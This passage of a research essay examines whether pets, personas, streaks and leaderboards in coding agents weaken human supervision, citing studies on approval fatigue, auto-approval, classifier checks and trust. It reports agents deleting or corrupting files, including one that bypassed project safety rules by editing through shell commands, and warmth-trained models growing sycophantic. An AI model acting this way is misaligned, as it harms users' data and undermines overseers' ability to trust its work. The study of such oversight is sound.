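Agents also change where people look. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had 11 students program in two 20-minute sessions. In one, the students used GitHub Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for them to apply. In the other, they used the Cursor code editor's agent, which made the changes itself. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar web application in the other. The researchers divided the screen recordings into cycles, each running from one prompt to the next.

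On their own projects, students read code in 29% of cycles with the agent, compared with 73% with the chat assistant. On the unfamiliar application, the figures were 34% and 62%. With the agent, they looked at the running app more often, in 83% of cycles compared with 47% with the chat assistant, and often went straight to it without reading the code or the agent's account of its work.

Trying the app is the best way to check the position of a button, but it is less likely to reveal that the web shop's export drops customers without telephone numbers. When the developer clicks the export button, a spreadsheet opens with names and numbers in it, and someone would have to count the rows to notice that customers are missing.

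The students also wore an EEG headset, which records the brain's electrical activity. The researchers used a ratio of two brain rhythms as an index of mental load. On students' own projects, the index had a median of about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and 2.0 times with the chat assistant. On the unfamiliar application, the medians were about 1.6 and 1.3 times. A second measure compares activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, and the researchers take it to show whether a person is drawn toward an activity or away from it. With the agent, this measure stayed near neutral, even on students' own projects. Schutz and colleagues call this "interest atrophy" and suggest that people lose interest in results they no longer produce themselves.

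The evidence on code reading is much stronger than the evidence on brain activity. The difference in code reading was large and statistically significant even with 11 students. The researchers described the EEG results but did not test them for significance, partly because one of the four combinations of tool and project had usable recordings from only three students. Wearable headsets are noisy, and a near-neutral reading is weak evidence that someone doesn't care. The two tools also differed in their editors and default language models.

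The finding on mental load fits what working developers report. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They most often gave that rating to reading code they had not written. And 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

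This suggests a different reason for weak checking from the one in the flight simulator. Some developers may skim because a long run of successes has made them complacent, others because reading unfamiliar code is tiring and there is always more of it. A reminder to stay alert might help the complacent developers. The tired ones would get more from smaller code changes, or from an agent that points out untested parts of its work.

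### Yes to nearly every prompt

Wang and colleagues found permission prompts in 15 of the 21 systems they examined. Such prompts can lead to what is usually called approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which by itself is weak evidence of fatigue. Most prompts concern harmless commands, which an attentive user would approve too. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve the other 99.9%.

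The experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence because the right answer was clear. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Only 143 refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, but approval fatigue would produce this pattern.

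The testers would also have caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed. The classifier let 116 through, and the testers who saw them refused six. However, the testers were working in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may have approved commands more readily than they would at work.

Working programmers describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought careful approval defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

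People may well overrate their own care in such surveys, but even careful reading has limits. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out that an approval prompt shows the command but not its effects. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file. They analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have. The user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. The design of the software around the model was a more common factor, contributing to 218.

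The survey by Salerno and colleagues also suggests that people check some requests more closely than others. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Most were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in an isolated environment, where it can do less harm. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but in Anthropic's experiment people usually failed to take this kind of care when an obviously dangerous command appeared in the middle of a routine task.

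### Who lets agents do more

Developers differ a good deal in how much autonomy they give their agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers about this for 11 kinds of work, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. Most of the remaining variation was not explained by either. So a developer who gives an agent more freedom than most people do in documentation is likely to do the same in security work.

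Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users are probably more likely both to hear about incidents and to get tired of prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or cause other serious harm, also reported checking six of the seven kinds of action less closely than other developers did.

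These are only associations, and knowing about incidents surely doesn't make anyone careless. But the results are evidence against the idea that developers click through prompts because they haven't been told about the danger. The exception was the habit of inspecting diffs. Developers who did this were less likely to carelessly approve four sensitive kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands.

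### More auto-approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on records of Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026, found that experienced users turned on full auto-approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 used it in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

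Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise. For example, a new user might answer 30 prompts in an afternoon and refuse two of them. A more experienced user with auto-approval might see no prompts but stop the agent twice when it heads in the wrong direction. In the records, the first user would appear never to interrupt and the second never to check permissions, which would be misleading because both corrected the agent twice.

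The experienced user's method lets them follow the overall direction of the work without judging 28 harmless commands along the way, and most of the problems that make developers step in are problems of direction. But an interruption, unlike a refusal, may come too late. This is a much more serious risk when the agent is deleting customers' orders than when it is editing a file under version control, which keeps the old version.

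The higher interruption rate may not mean that experienced users supervise much more closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often." The increase of four percentage points seems large compared with the original 5% but small compared with all turns. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. In a sample that Claude classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to go on alone. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have supervised differently from the start.

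The survey by Wu and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that people who give up one kind of check take up another. In 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action tested, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the prompts they still received. They were not more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access or extra human review. The survey did not measure how often developers interrupted agents, so the two sets of findings can both be true.

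Fewer interventions may also be justified if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Usage records don't include the share of the agent's mistakes that users stopped, so they can't be used to tell whether users are supervising differently or neglecting to supervise.

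It also matters what replaces the user's approval. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions. In Claude Code's bypass mode, where 25% of interactive sessions start, the agent acts without that check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People probably use the two modes for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a developer who leaves routine approvals to a classifier and spends the time reading diffs could well be supervising better than before, though that is harder to say of one who turns on bypass mode and leaves the agent unattended.

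### Noticing in time

Supervision by interruption works only if people notice trouble early enough. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from public bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 cases the person noticed only after the damage. Zhong and colleagues found that, where reports made the timing clear, 83% of users noticed harm immediately, but by then the files were often gone. Where they could judge whether the loss was permanent, at least some of it was in 40% of cases.

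Both collections overrepresent failures. People don't file bug reports when they refuse a dangerous command and carry on working, and Yan included only incidents with real consequences. So the collections can't show how often interruptions come too late. They are more useful for showing how things go wrong even when users are careful.

In 17 of Yan's 30 cases, the user relied on an existing control but could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user had put safety rules in a project subfolder, as the documentation allowed. The agent loaded the rules only when it opened a file with one particular tool. It edited files through shell commands instead, so it never loaded the rules, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. The user had set up a safeguard and nothing on the screen showed that it was not in use, so it would be unfair to call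 them complacent.

### What is left for a game feature to change

These findings give good support to part of the argument that game features make no meaningful difference. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed 61% of silent defects while using a plain editor with no pet, streak or score. The known influences on checking are also large, with programming skill and the defect itself each associated with differences of 40 percentage points or more in the catch rate. If a game feature lowered the catch rate by three percentage points, the effect would be hard to detect amid that variation.

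But none of these studies tested a game feature, so they can't rule out an effect that is hard to see. The strength of the other influences shows only that they deserve attention first. A game feature could also affect code review, where people who catch 39% of silent defects could get either better or worse.

Another problem with the argument is that reliability, workload and game features may not be separate causes, because a game feature could work by changing the others. In the flight simulator, complacency appeared only when people had other tasks. A usage reward gives a developer a reason to start a second agent while the first is still running, and a status pet makes it more comfortable to turn to something else. Visible failures may make people check more closely for a while, whereas a pet that waves after every clean finish signals that all is well. If Schutz and colleagues are right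 that people lose interest when an agent does the work, a character might restore some of that interest, but a user could be fond of the character and still not open the diff.

These are only possibilities, but they make the case for "no difference" stronger for some features than for others. The case is strongest for decoration such as a pet's hat, which adds no tasks, hides no failures and doesn't change the number of prompts, unless the pet's charm changes how much people trust the agent. It is weakest for rewards that encourage people to run more agents than they have time to check.

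## Whether pets and personas raise trust and reduce checking

The main worry about pets and personas is that users will like the character, trust the agent more as a result, therefore check its work less, and let errors through. If any of these steps doesn't occur, the character can't weaken supervision in this way, though it might in another.

To test whether pets and personas reduce checking by raising trust, we need to separate two measures of trust. Reported trust is what people say about a system on a questionnaire. Observed reliance is what they do, such as accepting its advice without checking it, and only reliance lets errors through.

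### The protests over /buddy

Some users liked their pets. Claude Buddy Checker (2026), a fan site, reports that /buddy disappeared on 10 April 2026, nine days after its launch, and that anyone who typed the command got the message "Unknown skill: buddy." Users complained on GitHub. In a complaint titled "Bring back /buddy — you took my friend away," a developer remembered a chick named Wobbleaux: "He danced. He wobbled." Another user reported the removal as a bug. A third complaint promised 511 reasons to bring the pets back, and the site says that 511 developers signed it. According to the site, Anthropic closed the complaints as "not planned" and said that /buddy had been an April Fools' feature.

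Steven Jieli Wu, in *Field Notes from a Solo Builder*, describes the reaction as grief. Some people left their terminals open to avoid losing their pets, and one wrote, "I might never close the Claude session that has Nuzzlecap." Wu had a reason to emphasize how much people cared, because he was promoting a replacement pet he had built.

The protests show that some people became attached to a small animated creature in little more than a week, but not how many did, since users who never noticed their pet or found it annoying had no reason to write. They also aren't evidence of weaker review, because a developer can miss having Wobbleaux and still read every diff. The only safety risk they suggest is that someone who keeps an old session running to save a pet won't get later fixes to the agent's permission rules, which is a separate problem from trust.

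### A car called Iris

*Brains or Beauty* gives some support to the second link, from liking to trust. In this experiment, people searched for answers with the help of virtual agents that varied in reliability and attractiveness. In questionnaires, attractiveness affected how trustworthy and accurate participants thought an agent was more than reliability did. Reliability did affect their behavior, but they acted as if they trusted an agent only when it was both reliable and attractive. A virtual pet may not affect trust in the same way as an attractive human face.

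The best-known experiment on humanlike machines had a different result. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. A third had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and a recorded woman's voice gave nearly the same explanations. The second and third groups therefore got much the same information, and the main difference was who seemed to be speaking.

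After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated how much they liked and trusted the car. On a second drive, another car pulled out and hit them in an almost unavoidable crash. The researchers measured how much each driver's heart rate rose, and raters judged from video how startled each driver looked. The researchers expected people who trusted the car to stay calmer.

Drivers with Iris were calmer than those with the plain self-driving car by 0.68 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average Iris driver was calmer than about 75% of the other group. But Iris drivers did not like their car significantly more, and their questionnaire answers did not show significantly more trust in it. The often-repeated finding that Iris raised trust rests on the bodily measures and on a combined score that includes them. If Iris did raise trust, it seems to have done so without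 making drivers like the car more, which does not fit the expected chain.

Staying calm in a crash is also different from failing to check. The closest measure to checking was the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road, which was less than 3% in both self-driving groups, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference. Iris might have made people careless on a three-hour drive, but the simulator drive was too short for them to get bored.

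### An adviser called SAM

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, came closer to measuring supervision. They asked 98 students to identify 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope, and analyzed results from 93 of the students. An automated adviser called SAM suggested what each ship was and which way it was heading, and the student accepted or rejected the suggestion. SAM was right half the time, always in clear weather and never in fog.

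Some students saw SAM as a humanlike robot and others as a camera lens modeled on HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*. SAM also had three different voices. The first was a monotone. The second rose and fell at random, as if SAM were sometimes sure and sometimes not. The third rose on the part of the answer that was wrong and fell on the parts that were right.

The researchers used a statistic called d′ (d-prime) to measure how well students used the advice. It converts the share of correct advice a person accepts and the share of incorrect advice they accept to standard scores, then subtracts the second from the first. Someone who accepts 85% of the correct advice and 15% of the incorrect advice has a d′ of about 2.1, while someone who accepts 99% and 1% has a d′ of about 4.7.

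| Version of SAM | How humanlike | Reported trust | Use of advice (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 1.56 | 4.93 | 2.87 |
| Robot face | 1.46 | 4.93 | 3.06 |
| Monotone voice | 0.93 | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Voice that varied at random | 1.65 | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Voice that revealed errors | 2.02 | 5.39 | 4.54 |

The face made no difference to reported trust, and the small difference in d′ could have been due to chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks because students did not find the robot more humanlike than the lens, although 17 people who saw both pictures in a follow-up survey did. The voices provide a better test because students found the randomly varying voice clearly more humanlike than the monotone. They used SAM's advice equally well with either voice. Only the voice that revealed errors improved their use of the advice, and the improvement was large.

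That voice marked every mistake SAM made. Coding agents can't do this, because an agent that could detect every silent defect would fix it. But an agent can often estimate roughly which parts of its work are doubtful. If the web shop's agent wrote confidently about the button and hesitantly about customers with missing details, the developer would know where to look. A tone that is cheerful about everything is more like the voice that varied at random, because it doesn't show which parts are doubtful.

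Carter and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a cartoon character shrugged to show when a partly automated car was uncertain. Drivers who saw the character reported more trust, relied on the car more appropriately and responded faster. Carter and colleagues attribute this to the information the shrug conveyed. They think a humanlike appearance alone may raise people's expectations at first, but experience soon corrects them.

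### Small effects on trust, smaller effects on errors

In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people played a virtual-reality game in which they assembled products with either a humanlike or a mechanical robot. Trust rose in both groups as they played, and the two groups ended with similar ratings. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley also found no improvement in trust from giving an automated agent simple humanlike features (*Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*).

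The experiments Carter and colleagues review suggest that characters change what people say more easily than what they do. In an investment game, participants preferred robots with more realistic faces but did not entrust them with more money. Humanlike features did not change how much participants relied on a bomb-disposal robot or on a drone that looked for potholes. In one exception, young participants trusted and relied on a medical app more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor, but older participants did not.

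A meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, which Carter and colleagues summarize, combined 25 studies from 1996 to 2005 on systems with humanlike faces. Having a face explained about 2% of the variation in reported trust and about 2% in behavior. The studies are old, and Yee and colleagues suspected that some participants were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Reani, He and Bao (2026) report in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* that more recent reviews of robot studies find a more consistent effect on trust.

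There is less evidence about the third link, from trust to checking. In the periscope experiment, reported trust correlated at 0.36 with how well people used SAM's advice, but the correlation was almost exactly zero among students who heard the randomly varying voice. A trust questionnaire may therefore be a poor measure of supervision when the character's manner carries no information. On the last link, Dissanayake and colleagues found that most people who missed a silent defect had done some checking of their own, so checking a little less would not always change the result.

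A rough calculation shows how quickly an effect shrinks along such a chain. If a character explains 2% of the variation in trust, the two correlate at about 0.14, the square root of 0.02. Suppose that trust correlates with reduced checking at 0.5, and reduced checking with missed defects at 0.5. Both values are guesses and probably too high. The correlation between having a character and missing a defect would then be 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.035. If half of all users had the character and reviewers caught around 39% of silent defects, the character would lower the catch rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

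Even an effect of that size could matter to a company that merges thousands of changes a month. The effect may also be larger than average for some people, such as beginners who have little to go by except the agent's manner.

### Trust after a mistake

Giving an agent a character might affect trust more after the agent has made a mistake than before. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites research in which people lost confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who made the same mistakes. If users treated a humanlike agent as they treat a person, they might keep trusting it longer after a mistake.

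de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost human*, tested this in three experiments. Participants received advice that gradually became less reliable, from a computer, an animated character or a human. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, an effect the researchers call trust resilience, and the difference was greater when participants were more uncertain. When the agents also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, the differences between them largely vanished. An apology may therefore do as much as a face.

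Whether this resilience helps supervision depends on how reliable the agent is. It would help a user who would otherwise abandon a reliable agent after one silly mistake. But the advisers in these experiments were getting worse, so participants who kept trusting them were miscalibrated. With coding agents, a visible failure seems to make people check the next task more carefully, and a character that softened the failure could prevent that extra checking.

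However, the effect may not be robust. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The advice came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and its reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust fell somewhat differently for each adviser, but the study found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

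The difference could be due to the vocabulary task or the number of participants, and familiarity may also play a part. Qadir and Mumtaz note that, in recent replications, people respond less socially to technologies they know well, but also think that conversational AI has revived these social responses. Someone who has used a coding agent every day for a year may no longer be charmed by its persona.

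### Personalities in language models

Unlike SAM, language models can write several paragraphs in character. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish anthropomorphic design, which adds humanlike cues such as names and faces, from anthropomorphism, the user's own tendency to see human qualities in the system. They argue that fluent language is itself a powerful cue, and that people may respond to a system as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer program. By this reasoning, an agent that writes "I checked the export and everything looks good" already gives users a strong humanlike cue, and putting a hat on the pet duck beside it may add very little.

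Reani and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 1,256 people used a financial adviser with different humanlike designs. People who found the adviser more humanlike had more confidence in its competence and felt more warmly toward it, and people with more of either kind of trust tended to see its advice as less risky. Participants who knew little about finance saw a humanlike adviser as more competent and its advice therefore as less risky, but the humanlike design made the advice seem riskier to those who knew a lot.

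If programming works the same way, a friendly persona would reassure beginners, who already catch the fewest silent defects, and make experts more wary. This is uncertain because the study measured how risky the advice seemed, and people who see less risk do not necessarily check less. The analysis also relied on how humanlike each person found the adviser, not only on which version they got. People inclined to trust chatbots may also be inclined to see them as human, which would produce some of the same pattern.

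Personality settings like the one in Codex have even less direct evidence behind them. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, 60 participants reported more trust after using a chatbot with eight sliders for its personality, including how lively, helpful and submissive it was. They talked to it about stress at work, a nightmare and leading a team, which gave them few errors to catch.

A personality could also make the output worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that five language models retrained to write more warmly had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks that included factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks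 hardly changed, so a company could easily overlook the problem.

If a warmer personality made an agent produce more defects, users could trust it no more than before, check just as carefully, and still miss more errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a silent defect, and reviewers catch 39% of the defects. About 31 get through. If a charming pet lowered the catch rate by 3.5 percentage points, about 32 would get through. If a warmer personality instead raised the number of defects from 50 to 60 and the catch rate stayed at 39%, about 37 would get through.

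It is unknown whether this happens with coding agents. Codex sets its tone through instructions instead of retraining the model, and the tests an agent runs on its code will expose some errors whatever its tone. The tendency to agree seems the more likely problem. If a developer insists that a fault is in the date code when it is in the database, an agent that tends to agree may spend an hour tidying up the date code. Automatic checks could all pass because the date code was never faulty.

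### Cute images and careful hands

Most pets in coding agents are cute rather than humanlike, and cuteness may have its own effects. In *The Power of Kawaii* (Nittono et al., 2012), students played a game of picking small objects out of holes with tweezers, before and after looking at pictures of animals. Those who saw puppies and kittens improved by 44%, and those who saw adult dogs and cats by 12%. In a second experiment, students searched for particular digits among many others. Pictures of baby animals improved their performance by about 16%, while pictures of adult animals or appetizing food made almost no difference.

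Before the first experiment, *Viewing cute images increases behavioral carefulness* (Sherman, Haidt and Coan, 2009) had reported that people did better at a similar tweezers game after seeing pictures of puppies and kittens. Reviewing code is more like searching for digits than like picking up small objects, so a cute pet might conceivably make someone read diffs more carefully.

In the study by Nittono and colleagues, students looked at cute pictures and did the task immediately afterward. A pet stays on the screen for hours, during which the user may stop noticing it or, if it keeps moving, find it distracting. Nittono and colleagues also suggest that cute images narrow the focus of attention. This could help a reviewer spot a wrong symbol in a line of code, but it might not help them notice that the code doesn't handle customers without telephone numbers.

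Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*, found that customers were more tolerant of service failures when the assistant was cute. Users can forgive only the errors they notice, so this tolerance wouldn't hide a defect, but it could make them check the agent's later work less closely. For example, after an agent with a cute persona breaks the login page, a developer might be less annoyed and so read its next few diffs less carefully.

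These two findings are compatible, because one concerns care during a task and the other concerns the reaction to a failure. A cute pet could make people slightly better at finding errors and slightly more forgiving when they find them. Researchers would have to measure both effects in the same users to know which matters more. Neither finding comes from people supervising an agent.

### From the pet to the agent

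A pet can reduce checking only through an extra step, because it is separate from the agent that edits the files. A user's fondness for the pet can affect how they review code only if trust in the pet carries over to the agent.

None of the experiments above tests this, because Iris was the car that drove and SAM was the system that gave the advice. The closest thing to evidence is how drivers assigned blame in the study by Waytz and colleagues. After the crash, drivers of the self-driving cars answered questions about how responsible the car, its designers and the company behind it were, and whether each deserved punishment. Drivers with Iris assigned 0.44 standard deviations less blame overall than drivers with the plain car. The researchers combined the answers into one score, so the name and voice may have improved people's opinion of the engineers as well as the car, or the whole difference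 could have come from the questions about the car.

Liking for a pet seems more likely to carry over into trust in the agent when the design presents the two as one thing. A Codex pet can report the agent's discoveries as its own, and a Hermes pet responds with hearts when the user praises the agent. A user of either could reasonably think the pet represents the agent. In /buddy, the pet sat to one side and watched, which made it easier to like the pet while distrusting the agent.

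Some users remember /buddy as giving feedback on code. Wu describes it as a companion that did so in character, and reports that some users believed a small, separate language model wrote its remarks. Such feedback raises a different problem from misplaced affection, because if a pet sometimes comments on bad code, a developer may take its silence as a sign that the code is good. The first pet that a contributor generated with Wu's replacement for /buddy illustrates this danger. It is a turtle that is prone to "missing the obvious bugs right in front of it" but also "radiates an unmistakable aura of competence."

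A commenting pet might also improve supervision. Sarcastic remarks about the agent's work could lower trust in the agent, which would help a user who had become too relaxed. So even if feelings about a pet do carry over to the agent, whether they raise or lower trust depends on what the pet says.

When the agent itself has the personality, trust doesn't need to carry over from a separate character, because the friendly sentences and the claim that the work is finished are in the same message. Unlike turning off a pet, turning off the personality changes the message's wording and may change which doubts the agent mentions.

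## Whether streaks, leaderboards and chance rewards crowd out checking

Pets and personas mainly threaten supervision by changing how much users trust the agent. Usage rewards can also reduce the time users have for checking, even if their trust stays the same. A developer who distrusts an agent may still give it three more tasks before going home to climb a leaderboard, and then have no time left to read what it wrote.

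Streaks, leaderboards and chance rewards crowd out checking only if they make people use the agent more and the extra use displaces review. There is good evidence, some of it from programmers, that such rewards change what people do, but much less evidence about their effect on review.

### Motivation, ability and a prompt

Many app designers use a model by BJ Fogg, founder of the Behavior Design Lab at Stanford University. *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009) introduced it as an aid to designing technology intended to change what people do. According to the model, people do something only when they are motivated, able and prompted to do it at the same moment. A prompt here is any cue to act, such as a notification, not the text that people type to an agent.

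Suppose a developer notices at six in the evening that their usage streak stands at 59 days and they haven't used the agent today. The number reminds them to use it, the wish to reach 60 motivates them, and typing one sentence to the agent is easy. The developer also has an unread diff from the morning. Reading it would take half an hour of concentration and wouldn't raise any score, and perhaps nothing on the screen reminds them to do it. The design favors running the agent over checking its work in all three respects.

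The model's weakness is that it is hard to prove wrong. The *Fogg Behavior Model* website calls it universal and says that when a behavior doesn't occur, at least one of the three elements is missing. Someone can therefore always conclude afterward that a developer failed to do something because motivation was too low. The model is useful for finding where a design favors use over review, but it can't predict how many developers will skip a review.

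Streaks, rankings and prize draws differ mainly in how they motivate users. Streaks make users want to avoid losing their run, rankings make them want to beat their colleagues, and prize draws make them curious about the next result.

### Why people protect a streak

The usual explanation for why streaks motivate people is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A developer with a 59-day streak cares more about not going back to zero than about reaching day 60. Silverman and Barasch (2022) give a slightly different explanation in *On or Off Track*, that keeping a recorded streak becomes a goal in itself, separate from the purpose of the activity. The two explanations fit together, since people mind losing a streak only if they have come to value it.

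INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes one of seven studies by Silverman and Barasch. Participants did three strength exercises and logged them in an app. They then did a fourth, but the researchers told some of them that the app had not logged it. When participants chose their next exercise, 66% of those with an intact streak did another strength exercise, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Everyone had done the same four exercises and knew it, so the difference of eight percentage points came from the app's record alone.

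Broken streaks had a stronger effect when people blamed themselves for the break, and a weaker one when they could repair the streak. Almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak. UDaily's *How streaks motivate us* describes an experiment in which people played the same games, but those whose play counted as a streak were much more motivated. A company could therefore just as well base a streak on days when a developer reviewed a diff.

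Streaks can also get more work out of people. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organizational behavior, describes six studies in which pay per task rose as people completed several in a row. These participants completed more work than people paid a higher but constant rate. The result concerns the amount of work, and someone racing through a run of tasks might do each one less carefully.

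People sometimes keep a streak going even when doing so defeats its purpose. *The dark side of streaking*, a study of recreational runners who had ended a long streak of daily runs, found that many had kept running for long periods while injured. It found no lasting harm, though, and most of those who were physically able went back to running regularly. A programmer might similarly give the agent a new task to keep a streak going on a day when the existing work badly needed review. But if one small request is enough to continue the streak, it may take only two minutes.

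### GitHub without its streak counters

The closest evidence on programmers comes from GitHub, the website where many of them store and share code. Until 19 May 2016, each user's profile showed the lengths of their current and longest streaks of daily contributions. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers could compare behavior before and after a change they had not arranged.

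Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions. They kept only developers whose location they could infer, because a change saved at eight in the evening in San Francisco has the next day's date in GitHub's records. The first two rows of the table compare streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those that began in the first ten weeks of 2017, and the other rows compare the year before the removal with the year after it.

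| Measure | With counters | Without counters |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Average length of streaks over 14 days | Nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Days with only one contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made on weekends, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| The same, for developers who reached a 20-day streak | 24.3% | 24.0% |

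Very long streaks became less than half as common without the two counters on the profile page, a large effect for such a small feature. The other changes were modest. A 60-day streak would include about 22 single-contribution days with the counters and 19 without them. Most of these days therefore happened for other reasons, though the developers who kept up long streaks without a counter may have been unusually dedicated.

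The effect on weekend work is less certain. Over a full year, the share of weekend work barely changed. Moldon and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the weeks just before and after the removal, and estimated drops of 2.4 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on how many weeks they included. Estimates that vary this much are a weak basis for saying how much weekend work the counters caused.

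The researchers identified about 1,600 developers who had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up within days after the streak counters were removed, but others continued without them and stopped almost exactly at 100 days.

The study has no comparison group, because GitHub removed the counters for everyone, and a colored calendar of each user's activity stayed on the profile. More importantly for supervision, Moldon and colleagues did not measure code quality or how carefully anyone reviewed the code. They doubt that people who logged in to make one contribution did useful work, which is plausible but untested. Keeping a streak was also harder in 2016, because developers usually had to write something themselves. With an agent, a contribution made only to keep a streak takes less time away from review but can add hundreds of lines for somebody to read.

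### Token rankings at Meta, Amazon and Salesforce

Rankings work through social comparison, the habit of judging how well we are doing by comparing ourselves with people like us. Moldon and colleagues looked for this on GitHub, where developers who followed each other could see each other's streaks. Developers with streaks of at least 32 days tended to be connected to one another, but this clustering was about half as strong in the year after the streak counters were removed, which suggests that some people had been keeping up with their friends. For streaks of at least eight days, the clustering did not change.

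The best-known of the 2026 token rankings was Claudeonomics, a leaderboard that a Meta employee built and named after Anthropic's model. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard." Employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. The leaderboard went offline two days after the news site The Information reported on it. The reason given in a notice was that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked.

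A list of 250 names can include only about 0.3% of 85,000 employees, so most people at Meta had little hope of a title. An expected minimum for spending on AI can put pressure on many more. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes a Salesforce tool that showed developers their own AI spending, updated every 15 minutes, beside the company's expected minimum, then $170 a month. Many developers used another tool to look up what their colleagues had spent and aimed slightly above the average, which would keep pushing the average up if enough people did it.

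Salesforce also awards badges called Champion, Innovator and Legend. 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies* reports that employees earn them by completing training courses, not by using AI, and that a leaderboard shows who has not completed the courses. About 30% of employees had the lowest badge. In several teams, use of Agentforce, the company's own product for building agents, had fallen by more than 60%, so the badges evidently didn't guarantee more use. A spokesperson said that the leaderboards were not meant to encourage competition and had nothing to do with performance ratings. An employee told 404 Media that staff expected AI use to affect their ratings anyway.

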